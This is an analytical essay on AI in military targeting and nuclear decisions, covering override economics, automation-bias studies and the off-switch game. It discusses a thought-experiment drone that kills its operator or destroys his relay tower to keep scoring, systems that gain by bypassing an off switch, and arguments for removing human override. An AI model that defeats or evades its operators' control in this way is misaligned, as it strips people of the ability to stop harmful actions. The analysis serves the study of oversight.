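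The head-on attacks may not have been a mistake. The training rule protects people in practice fights, and an air force might accept the danger for a cheap aircraft with nobody aboard. But if the aircraft cost tens of millions of dollars and the squadron needed it the next day, the objective should have included getting it back. A designer who looked only at the duel could not tell which case applied.

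### RAND's two Cold War games

People can also be more willing to do terrible things when a game's design leaves out what would make them hesitate. In the mid-1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, each built a game about the Cold War. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* uses RAND's archives to compare the two games.

The mathematicians' game had 19 countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities, and fixed rules that determined the effects of each move. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, described a player as "something like an analogue computer" that takes in stimuli and puts out decisions. In one play, the United States and the Soviet Union began by attacking each other with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied both. The final round also ended in atomic war.

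RAND's social scientists thought this absurd and built a slower game with few fixed rules. Regional specialists played governments as they thought those governments would act, referees could reject unreasonable moves, and a "Committee on Nature" introduced events outside any government's control, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. They played it four times in 1955 and 1956, and three senior American diplomats joined the last round. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the rounds. W. P. Davison of RAND wrote that players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

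The mathematicians' game treated deaths from hydrogen bombs as the loss of one more resource. In its table of losses, one kind of attack destroyed 50 percent of the target's capital, 30 percent of its population and 30 percent of its military forces. Jim Lipp, who worked on the same subject at RAND, calculated that a hydrogen bomb used in Europe would kill nearly two million people at best. He said the idea made him "nearly throw up", and he asked to leave the project.

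*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference between the games mainly to abstraction, but acknowledges that the cause is uncertain. The mathematicians' players may not have taken their game seriously, or may have wanted to see what would happen. The table of losses suggests another explanation. The same level of attack destroyed 50 percent of capital and 30 percent of the population if the attacker had not yet been hit that year and the target had not been attacked the year before, but 30 percent and 15 percent in other cases. If the players applied the table as written, a country that waited to be hit could do only about half as much damage in return, so striking first was good play.

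The two games also had different players and few rounds, which makes them weak evidence about emotion. A larger set of games supports part of the argument. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 games from 1958 to 1972 that followed the social scientists' model, and players used nuclear weapons in only two. They rarely called nuclear use immoral and talked more about deterrence, practicality and reputation, consequences that a narrow rule for victory can leave out.

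*The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (Bennett and Davis, 1984) describes a RAND system for gaming conventional and nuclear wars in which software could play any or all of the sides. The system was a tool for analysis, and its designers were still learning how to combine people and machines in it. When software plays every side, nobody is in Lipp's position. The same difficulty arises when language models play crisis games.

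### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving final permission for each strike. According to the conference summary reproduced in Willison (2023), the drone had been trained to prefer destroying sites, so it treated the operator's refusals as interference with its mission and attacked the operator. After further training not to attack people, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send orders.

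None of this happened, even in a simulation. The Air Force denied having run any such test, and Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports Hamilton's correction that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their most advanced models had gone beyond their authorised scope. Those reports make the story easier to believe, but they are not evidence about any drone.

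Suppose, as a thought experiment, that a drone earns a point for each missile site it destroys, and its operator refuses permission for three of ten sites. The drone scores 7 if it obeys the operator and 10 if it kills the operator and destroys every site. A five-point penalty for killing the operator cuts the second score to 5, but the drone can still score 10 by destroying the tower that relays the operator's orders. Each new penalty rules out one way of getting around the operator, but the drone still has an incentive to find another.

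A better rule would award points only for strikes the operator had approved. The drone would then lose by cutting the link, since it could earn no more points, but it could still gain by making the three doubtful sites look like good targets on the operator's screen. PolitiFact describes a human giving the final instruction in Hamilton's story, so the imaginary system formally met the rule requiring human consent, but its objective gave it an incentive to defeat that rule.

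### How far better specification could go

Someone who trusts careful design could reply that these cases are failures of particular scores, which better scores would correct. The three plans support this argument, because B beats the other two for any weight between 0.000004 and 0.0014. The upper figure is more than 300 times the lower, so two ministers who disagree enormously about the harm of losing the port could still agree on B. A rough weight can also rule out terrible plans, which is often all that designers need.

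A written weight can also be easier to inspect than a general's judgement. An investigator can read the value of w in the software, change it and see what the system would have done. If a staff chooses Plan A because its officers are tired and angry, no one may ever discover how they valued civilian lives. The advantage of software depends on the government keeping the records and letting someone outside the project see them.

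Simulation can expose bad objectives before anyone gets hurt. After AlphaDogfight, DARPA moved similar programs into a real aircraft, the X-62A, and required them to follow safety rules made for human pilots. In 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, and DARPA said its safety pilots never had to switch the software off. This is good evidence that developers can add a missing constraint to a fast machine. However, pilots had already worked out these rules for two aircraft in a test area, and many more things could go wrong in a town full of people.

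A more ambitious remedy is to build a machine that is uncertain about its own objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, showed that such a machine can have a reason to let a person switch it off. Suppose a system thinks a strike has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to the government and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 points of damage. Striking without asking is worth 2 points on average (6 − 4). If a commander knows which case it is and will stop a bad strike, letting her decide is worth 6 points on average, so the system serves her aims best by leaving the switch alone.

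This result depends on how often the commander is wrong and how uncertain the system is about its purpose. If she makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, leaving the decision to her has an expected value of 6 − 10e, which falls below 2 once she is wrong in more than 40 percent of cases. If the system is certain that its only purpose is to raise the probability of victory, it learns nothing from her objection, and being stopped only lowers its score.

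An objective is easiest to specify well for a single air-defence weapon. Destroying an incoming missile is close to what the crew wants, and the main omissions, such as falling debris and friendly aircraft, are few enough to list. The objective is harder to specify for a system that recommends targets, because much depends on who is in a building, and harder still for a campaign planner, where the definition of victory may have to hold for weeks. In nuclear decisions there is almost no experience from which to decide how much weight each outcome should get, as Wiener saw, and a war could leave both governments worse off than any result either would call defeat.

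### Harm that the system does not measure

An objective can include only what someone has measured or estimated. Suppose Plan B destroys the port's water works. The system's estimate of 200 deaths covers only the strikes, but disease and cold kill another 1,500 people over the winter. If all 1,700 deaths are counted, C beats B once w exceeds about 0.00016, instead of 0.0014. If a minister had set w at 0.0005, the system would have chosen B even though C was better by the minister's own weighting.

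Adding a term for damage to water supplies would fix that omission but leave others. A strike can frighten doctors into leaving, persuade an ally to withdraw its support or bring recruits to the enemy, and these effects may take months to appear. Software can account for them only if it has variables for them. A commander may also fail to foresee them, but she can hesitate over a plan because something about it seems wrong.

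Searching through more plans can make unmeasured harm worse. Suppose there are 1,000 plans, each of which would kill 300 people. The system estimates this correctly for 990 of them but predicts only 150 deaths for the other ten. If designers cap predicted deaths at 200, only the ten plans with faulty estimates pass. The cap then selects for error, and a wider search will tend to find more such plans. This could help explain why the toll in the river town was so far above the forecast.

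Designers can reduce the effect by having separate software, or people, re-estimate the harm of the chosen plan. This works well if the second estimate fails in different ways from the first, but not if both rely on the same outdated map of who lives where.

### Aims that change during the fighting

The aim itself may also change. At hour six in the river town, the government might open ceasefire talks, or an ally might threaten to stop sending ammunition if many more civilians die. If a war serves a political purpose, as Clausewitz held, either event changes what the town is worth, but the system would continue to act on the town's original value.

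Wiener noticed a small version of this in checkers. The programs of his day used the same strategy throughout a game, which worked well while the board was full. Near the end, when few pieces remained and moving into position mattered more than direct attack, they finished off opponents clumsily. He thought a second round of analysis could produce a separate policy for the endgame. This is possible in checkers because anyone can see when the board is nearly empty, but governments in a war often disagree about whether the end is near.

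An objective of winning also leaves out when to measure victory. Joseph Goldsen, who helped to design the social scientists' game at RAND, observed that countries differ greatly in how long they will wait for results. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* records his further point that history contains many ruinous victories and some defeats that later proved to be blessings. A system that maximises the chance of holding a town the next morning may choose a plan that makes the town ungovernable within months.

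A government whose aims change during an operation could revise the system's objective to match, but doing so means overriding the system. Specifying the objective better in this way requires a working override, so it cannot be a reason to do without one.

### No agreed price for a life

Goldsen also thought that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted different numbers of casualties. That view may have reflected American analysts' beliefs about their enemy as much as Soviet thinking. Even within one country, officials value lives very differently depending on the purpose. In 2023, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million when it assessed safety measures. American forces in Iraq commonly offered the family of a civilian they had killed up to $2,500, and described the money as an expression of sympathy, not as the value of the person.

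Neither figure would be a sensible source for w. The transport figure comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, which is different from what a state may do to people who gain nothing from its victory. The legal rule of proportionality does not specify a number either.

Writers on military ethics disagree about whose lives should count for more. In 2005 the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin argued that, in fighting terrorism, a state's duty to protect its own soldiers comes before its duty to civilians who are neither its citizens nor under its control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should accept the same risks to spare those civilians as they would to spare civilians of their own country.

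Suppose the system has two ways of carrying out Plan B, with the same chance of victory. Using artillery would kill 200 civilians and 60 of the army's own soldiers, while sending in infantry would kill 40 civilians and 150 soldiers. If every life counts equally, the infantry plan is better because it would kill 190 people rather than 260. If a soldier's life counts for more than about 1.8 civilian lives, the artillery plan is better. Kasher and Yadlin's ranking could justify a ratio that high, while Margalit and Walzer's argument supports using infantry. Better data about the town would make the four death tolls more accurate, but someone would still have to choose the ratio before the system could rank the two plans.

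## Whether a human can intervene in time and for the better

A commander who can stop the system can correct for an objective that leaves something out, but only if she notices the mistake in time. If she also stops many sound strikes, she may do more harm than good.

### When an override is worth having

An army can compare the harm that an operator prevents with the harm that she causes. Averaged over the actions a system takes, an override is worth having if

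t[p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·C] > K

where p is the chance that an action is wrong, h is the chance that the operator stops a wrong action, and f is the chance that she stops a right one. L is the harm she averts by stopping a wrong action, and C is the cost of a mistaken stop, such as an enemy gun that survives and keeps firing. The chance that she can act in time is t. K is the fixed cost, per action, of the link, the crew and their training.

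Suppose that p is 0.02, f is 0.05, C is 10 and t is 0.5.

| h | L | Value per action, before the fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.49) = about 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.49) = about −0.05 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.5 × (0.12 − 0.49) = about −0.19 |

The operator in the last row is as good as the one in the first, but her army no longer counts civilian harm, so L covers only the army's own losses from a bad strike, such as a wasted missile. An army that judges overrides only by their effect on winning may therefore conclude that it should remove them.

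With L at 100, the operator must be at least 4.9 times as likely to stop a wrong action as a right one (0.98 × 10 ÷ 2). More time to intervene does not change this required ratio, but it increases the benefit from an operator who exceeds it and the harm from one who falls short.

The formula describes a veto rule, under which the action goes ahead if the operator runs out of time, whereas a consent rule would stop it. Stopping an action prevents 2 units of harm on average (0.02 × 100) but loses 9.8 units of benefit (0.98 × 10). If the operator in the first row ran out of time on half of the actions, switching to a consent rule would lower the value of her override from about 0.36 to about −3.5. A consent rule works better when the target will still be there after a delay, or when a wrong action is so harmful (here, more than 490 units) that doing nothing is the safer default.

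The values also differ between the four levels of decision. In missile defence, t is small and C is large, because a mistaken stop lets a missile through. If C were 100 here too, even the better operator would do more harm than good by vetoing individual shots. For a list of targets, C is often small and t depends mainly on how many people the army assigns to the work. A campaign planner leaves plenty of time to intervene, but stopping its plan halfway may strand whole brigades. In nuclear warning, p is very high, since every warning of a large-scale nuclear attack so far has been false.

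These averages help an army decide whether to build an override, but a commander deciding whether to use one needs to know the chance that this particular action is wrong. With L at 100 and C at 10, she should stop the action once that chance exceeds about 9 percent (10 ÷ 110). Given the death toll in the river town and the error rates assumed earlier, the chance that the operation had gone badly wrong was about half. She should therefore stop it, unless a mistaken stop would do as much harm as letting a bad operation run.

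### When a system gains by deferring to a person

A system can use the same calculation to decide whether to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al.) gives a robot three options: act at once and bypass the person, propose the action and wait for her answer, or switch itself off. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better of the other two options.

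In the first row, an action is worth 10 with probability 0.98 and −100 with probability 0.02, so acting at once is worth 7.8 on average. Waiting for the operator is worth 8.51 if she always has time to answer. The difference, 0.71, is the bracketed amount in the override formula (1.2 − 0.49). A system that shares its government's aims therefore gains by deferring whenever the operator's judgement is worth having. If the system sets the harm of a wrong action at 10 instead of 100, the difference becomes −0.37, and it does better by its own score if it bypasses her.

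Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than acting without it, and is better whenever the system thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

For a person who makes mistakes, they assume that the system's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait is then

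Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(override)

Here π is the chance that the person lets the action go ahead, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that chance rises as the action becomes more valuable. Pr(override) is the chance that the person goes against the system's best guess. The first term is larger when the system is unsure and the person can tell good actions from bad. The second is what the system would expect to lose if overrides were random. Their example of a bad override is a toddler overruling an autonomous car on the way to preschool, since the car has a clear task and the toddler can't judge its driving. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a system has less reason to defer when it is too certain of what people want and knows that they choose badly.

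Designers can't solve the problem of human override by making every system very uncertain about its objective, because the systems would then be ineffective. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, effectiveness fell more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from, which suggests the loss could be severe for software that compares thousands of campaign plans.

Their model of human error may also be too optimistic for war. It assumes that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, but military crews have made some of their worst mistakes when they thought they were about to die.

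### Petrov, the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, but Petrov reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket exhaust.

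Petrov later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and that he distrusted the warning system because it had entered service so recently. Ground radars also showed no missiles, but this was weak evidence at first because they could detect a missile only after it had risen above the horizon.

No one knows whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though people often say he did. He could not launch missiles himself, and the officers and politicians above him might also have doubted the warning. Much of the story comes from interviews he gave years later, in which he said he had been far from certain. Still, he is a good example of an operator who contributed an idea of what a real attack would look like, which the machine lacked.

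On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigators found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code, but the crew had told the captain it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

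Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. This probably overstates what Aegis did. Its data were right, but the crew had to work out from them what the aircraft was, and the equipment made this difficult. The main displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. One operator also seems to have picked up a military code from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airport.

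The commander of a nearby American frigate, the Sides, had judged that the same aircraft was no threat. The Vincennes crew made the decision to shoot, and they were not overriding a machine that had decided to hold fire. The case is better evidence that frightened people can misread correct data.

The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 killed three airmen. On 23 March a battery's software classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed it was heading for them and had about a minute to decide. According to Britain's Ministry of Defence, the battery was operating without its full communications equipment, and the crew's training had focused more on recognising threats than on false alarms.

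On 2 April the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* describes how an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently without realising that in automatic mode they would fire at once. The missiles they fired shot down a US Navy fighter.

These accidents are the standard examples of operators who trusted a machine too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a more complicated cascade, in which an error by the automated aid combined with an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. The Tornado case also shows how fear can discourage a veto. The operators might have died if they had wrongly stopped a shot at a real missile, but when they wrongly let the shot go ahead, it killed the people in the aircraft. Operators in that position may fire on a fairly small chance that the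 threat is real, even if the software displays how uncertain its assessment is.

Nobody can estimate h or f from these cases, because the cases are famous for how they ended. Experiments give better estimates of these rates, though they test people under much easier conditions.

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants used a guide to an aircraft's features to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each picture.

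Horowitz and Kahn gave most participants advice after each answer, attributing it to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing, and they chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong. These participants could then change their answer. Participants in one of the nine conditions received no advice and had to keep their first answer.

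Participants who received advice changed their answer 23 percent of the time. Among those advised by the algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while people who know more rely on it more sensibly.

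The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the size of the survey suggests. The main measure was whether people changed their answer, which was sensible if the advice was right. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to almost any adviser.

Skilled participants, who got every practice picture right, changed their answer about 20 percent of the time when the survey described the algorithm as well tested, and 16 percent when it described it as still in testing. Those who did badly in practice followed the algorithm about equally often in both cases. If operators behave similarly, telling them how reliable a system is will mainly help those who can already do the task without it.

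In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77 percent of practice pictures right, compared with 52 percent for the survey group.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference,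 but say their study can't prove it.

They also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and take this as evidence that people ignore good advice from algorithms more often than they follow bad advice. But their 516 cadet trials are close to the total expected if they had counted every easier round with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). In that case, a cadet who named the aircraft correctly and kept her answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected its advice. The 45 percent may therefore consist largely of trials in which people had no reason to change their answers.

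The error rate of 8.3 percent is only weak evidence that h is above 0.9, much better than the 0.6 in the invented example. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while someone reviewing a list of recommended targets sees the software's answer first. About half of the advice was wrong, so the cadets had reason to stay alert. They did ten pictures in safety, and the study did not test whether they would notice a problem that the software had failed to mention.

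Real systems are right much more often, which may make people worse at catching the systems' mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people follow bad advice more often when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose better software cuts p from 0.02 to 0.005, but the operator relaxes and h falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If she still stops 5 percent of sound actions, the value of her override falls from about 0.36 to −0.17. The army is still better off with the new software, but it would have to retrain the operator or change her job.

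### Many targets, little time

Israel's Lavender system is the best-known case in which reviewers reportedly had too little time. Anonymous sources said that reviewers spent 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking the target's sex, and that the system had a 10 percent error rate. Israel's army has acknowledged using a database to cross-reference intelligence, but denies that it is a list of people to attack. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted.

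If Kahn and colleagues are right, giving reviewers more time would have solved only part of the problem, because commanders had already decided how much error to tolerate. If the original reports are right, the check could catch a woman listed by mistake but not a man with the same name as a militant. Suppose it caught 20 percent of the mistakes. Out of 1,000 names, 100 would be wrong, and the reviewers would remove 20. The check would be worth having by the formula, but it would still leave 80 people wrongly marked as militants.

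The American claim of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign works out to about one every 86 seconds. That pace doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many people can work at once. Seven people working around the clock could give each of 1,000 targets ten minutes, and planners may have studied some of them for years.

The number of people handling targets matters more than the pace. Before the Iran war, according to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If each group handled 1,000 targets a day, the older cell would have had one target for every two people, and the newer one 50 targets per person. Central Command does not appear to have published how many people reviewed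 the targets in Iran.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the Iran campaign, 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials put the number of dead at 168 or more, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a UN mission's count of 157. The school stood less than 100 yards from a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016.

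The Pentagon has not officially disclosed whether AI helped select the school as a target. In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried Bloomberg's account of the three causes and an official's statement that the investigation was still under way. As of early December, the report still appears to be unpublished.

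In March, former officials had given a different account to the news site Semafor. They believed human analysts had missed the changes in satellite images or had failed to put the school in the targeting database (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The compound was probably on a list of targets that Central Command had built up over decades, and reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike.

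Both accounts could be true. Analysts could have left an old error in the database, Maven could have recommended the site because of it, and a person could have approved the recommendation. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

In either account, more time might not have helped. If the reviewers relied on a record that called the site a military base, they could have studied it all day and still approved the strike. The New Indian Express reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had its own website. For this kind of mistake, h depends on whether reviewers look beyond the data that produced the recommendation.

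### A drone with no operator link

The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 reportedly had no link to an operator. If so, no one could intervene after launch, and only limits set beforehand could restrict what it hit.

Investigators have published good evidence that Russia is experimenting with such drones, but less evidence about this particular flight. The drone had no antennas for remote control, according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita about the New York Times investigation. That alone does not prove that the drone chose its own target, because a drone without antennas could follow a programmed route.

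The stronger evidence is an unencrypted computer module. It contained images of terrain, and code that Ukrainian experts interpreted as training to recognise objects such as propane tanks. However, the Nvidia computers the reporters saw came from two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies said this would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings were confirmed.

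The headline *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) goes further than this evidence, since operators had reportedly sent the drone to that petrol station. It is therefore also doubtful that a link to a pilot would have saved anyone, because a pilot who wanted to hit the station would probably not have turned the drone away, however much time he had.

### Raising the chance of a good intervention

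An army that wants better interventions can start by giving each person fewer decisions. In the invented example, raising h from 0.2 to 0.6 is worth 0.4 units per action. Over 1,000 actions a day, that comes to 400 units, or the harm of four wrong actions. This gives the army some idea of how much it should be willing to spend on extra analysts. The army can also assign analysts to the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. A strike on an occupied building needs more of their time than one on a radar in the desert.

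A second reviewer with independent information can help too, but the gain may be small. Suppose two people each stop 60 percent of wrong actions and 5 percent of right ones, their judgements are independent, and either can stop a strike. Together they stop 84 percent of the wrong actions but also nearly 10 percent of the right ones, so the amount inside the brackets rises only from 0.71 to about 0.72.

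Reducing the loss from a mistaken stop helps much more. If an objection only delays the strike while someone checks, C might fall from 10 to 1, and the amount would rise to about 1.58. The duty to suspend attacks already allows for such a pause.

The information used to check a system also has to come from a separate source. In November 1979, the computers of the North American air-defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack after someone loaded a training exercise by mistake. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing. After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Such software could have found the school by comparing recent satellite images or searching the web, but it would have confirmed the error if it had consulted only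 the old database.

Operators also need practice at rejecting targets. Airport security managers insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays their staff inspect, and armies could mix known mistakes into a reviewer's list of targets, with a safeguard to ensure that nobody acts on them. Reviewers would then see mistakes often enough to stay alert, and the army could measure h and f directly. Practice at taking over would raise t. The staff in the river town had gone ten hours without running the battle. If they had run one part of it by hand throughout, they might have been ready to take control much sooner.

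Human override does not work if operators expect to be punished for stopping a strike. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly during the alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the results are the same. Under a veto rule, a bad strike goes ahead unless the operator stops it, so she may feel safer doing nothing. A consent rule requires her to approve a strike before it can happen. Commanders who use a veto rule could offset the incentive to do nothing by examining the strikes that operators let through as closely as the ones they stop.

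But operators who face no penalty might stop too many strikes. In the invented example, with h at 0.6, the override loses its value once f passes about 12 percent. An army can watch for this and respond with training rather than punishment, because operators who are punished for honest mistakes may stop objecting altogether.

The operator also needs the authority to stop the system herself. If the corps commander had to reach a superior for permission first, and this took 40 minutes, the system would order about 27 more strikes in the meantime. At the rate assumed earlier, about 15 more people would die.

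## Deterrence and escalation when no one can stop the system

An override lets a commander stop a mistake, but it may also give an enemy hope that she will use it to back down. Some strategists therefore argue that a country is safer if nobody, including its own leaders, can stop its system from carrying out a threat.

### Commitment

The argument starts from a weakness in nuclear threats. Suppose a government threatens to use nuclear weapons if its ally is invaded, and the potential invader has them too. Once the invasion has happened, carrying out the threat would not undo it and would probably lead to the destruction of the government's own cities. Its leaders would then have strong reason to back down, and an enemy who realizes this may invade.

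The American economist Thomas Schelling looked for a solution to this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). One answer is commitment, which means making yourself unable to back down. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve if he sees this. A government could do something similar by letting a computer launch its missiles, because a computer will carry out its instructions even when the result is suicidal.

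This is the strongest case for removing the override, and it is partly humanitarian. If the threat works, the machine never launches and nobody dies. A leader who keeps control because she dreads killing millions could make an attack more tempting, and more people could die than if she had given up control.

How much the machine adds depends on how believable the threat already is. Suppose an attacker would gain g if the defender did nothing and lose r if the defender retaliated, and that he puts the chance of retaliation at q. Attacking pays only if

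(1 − q) × g > q × r

so he should hold back once q exceeds g ÷ (g + r). If retaliation would cost him 99 times what he could gain, that threshold is 1 percent. A defender whom he thinks 5 percent likely to retaliate has already deterred him, and raising the figure to 100 percent achieves nothing more. Schelling made a related point when he wrote of threats that leave "something to chance". Leaders who would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still frighten an opponent by raising the risk that a crisis gets out of hand.

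Automation adds the most credibility to threats that enemies would otherwise doubt. Leaders whose own cities are being destroyed may well retaliate, and enemies tend to assume they will. Enemies find it harder to believe that leaders would start a nuclear war to defend a distant ally or to keep land they have just conquered. An air-defence battery does not need automation to make its threat credible, since everyone expects its crew to shoot at incoming missiles.

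The corps commander could try commitment on a smaller scale by telling the enemy force that nobody can stop her system until it has taken the river town. If the enemy troops believed her and withdrew, she would save lives on both sides. But the threat also has to leave them a way out, because troops who think the system will keep firing after they surrender gain nothing by surrendering. The system would have to stop by itself when they surrendered, and its sensors might not recognise the surrender.

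### Kahn's doomsday machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the RAND strategist Herman Kahn took the idea to its limit by imagining a computer connected to sensors across the United States and to a device, deep underground, that could kill everyone on Earth. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the country, the computer would set off the device. Kahn did not want anyone to build this doomsday machine. He used it to test whether people really wanted the most effective deterrent possible.

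Herman Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident and controllable. His hypothetical Doomsday Machine met most of these criteria, but nobody could control it. If deterrence failed even once, the machine would kill far too many people, and no one could stop it. Kahn reported that almost everyone he asked rejected the machine. The exceptions were some scientists and engineers who, he thought, had concentrated too much on making deterrence effective.

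They had left out how many people would die if the machine failed, which is the same mistake a designer makes by scoring war plans only on their chance of victory.

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it when a rogue American general orders an attack. A threat of retaliation cannot deter an enemy who has not heard of it. Even an announced machine might not have stopped the general, who was ignoring his own government's wishes.

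### Perimeter and the official in the bunker

The Soviet Union built a system with some of these features, called Perimeter and nicknamed "Dead Hand", which entered service in 1985. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, Perimeter did nothing until someone activated it. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

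Perimeter therefore required human action at two points or more, since someone had to switch it on and someone in the bunker had to launch. Other accounts leave out the person in the bunker. RAND describes a system that allows a launch without oversight or live commands from national leaders, which is true even if a junior officer makes the final decision. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes the remaining missiles as launching once the sensors detect flashes and radioactivity. The journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version and decided against it, which may explain the confusion.

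Perimeter was a poor example of commitment, because Moscow kept it secret and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, later gave a different reason for building it, which was to keep Soviet leaders from acting in haste. In his account, a leader warned of an attack could wait to see whether it was real, because the country could still retaliate if he died.

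The official in the bunker would have weakened deterrence only slightly, even if Washington had known about him. If American planners had thought there was a one-in-five chance he would refuse to launch, they would still have faced an 80 percent chance of retaliation. With stakes as unequal as those in the example above, they should have held back even if they expected him to refuse nine times out of ten. The benefit was that he might have stopped a launch caused by an error, although he would have had little to go on besides the sensors and a dead telephone.

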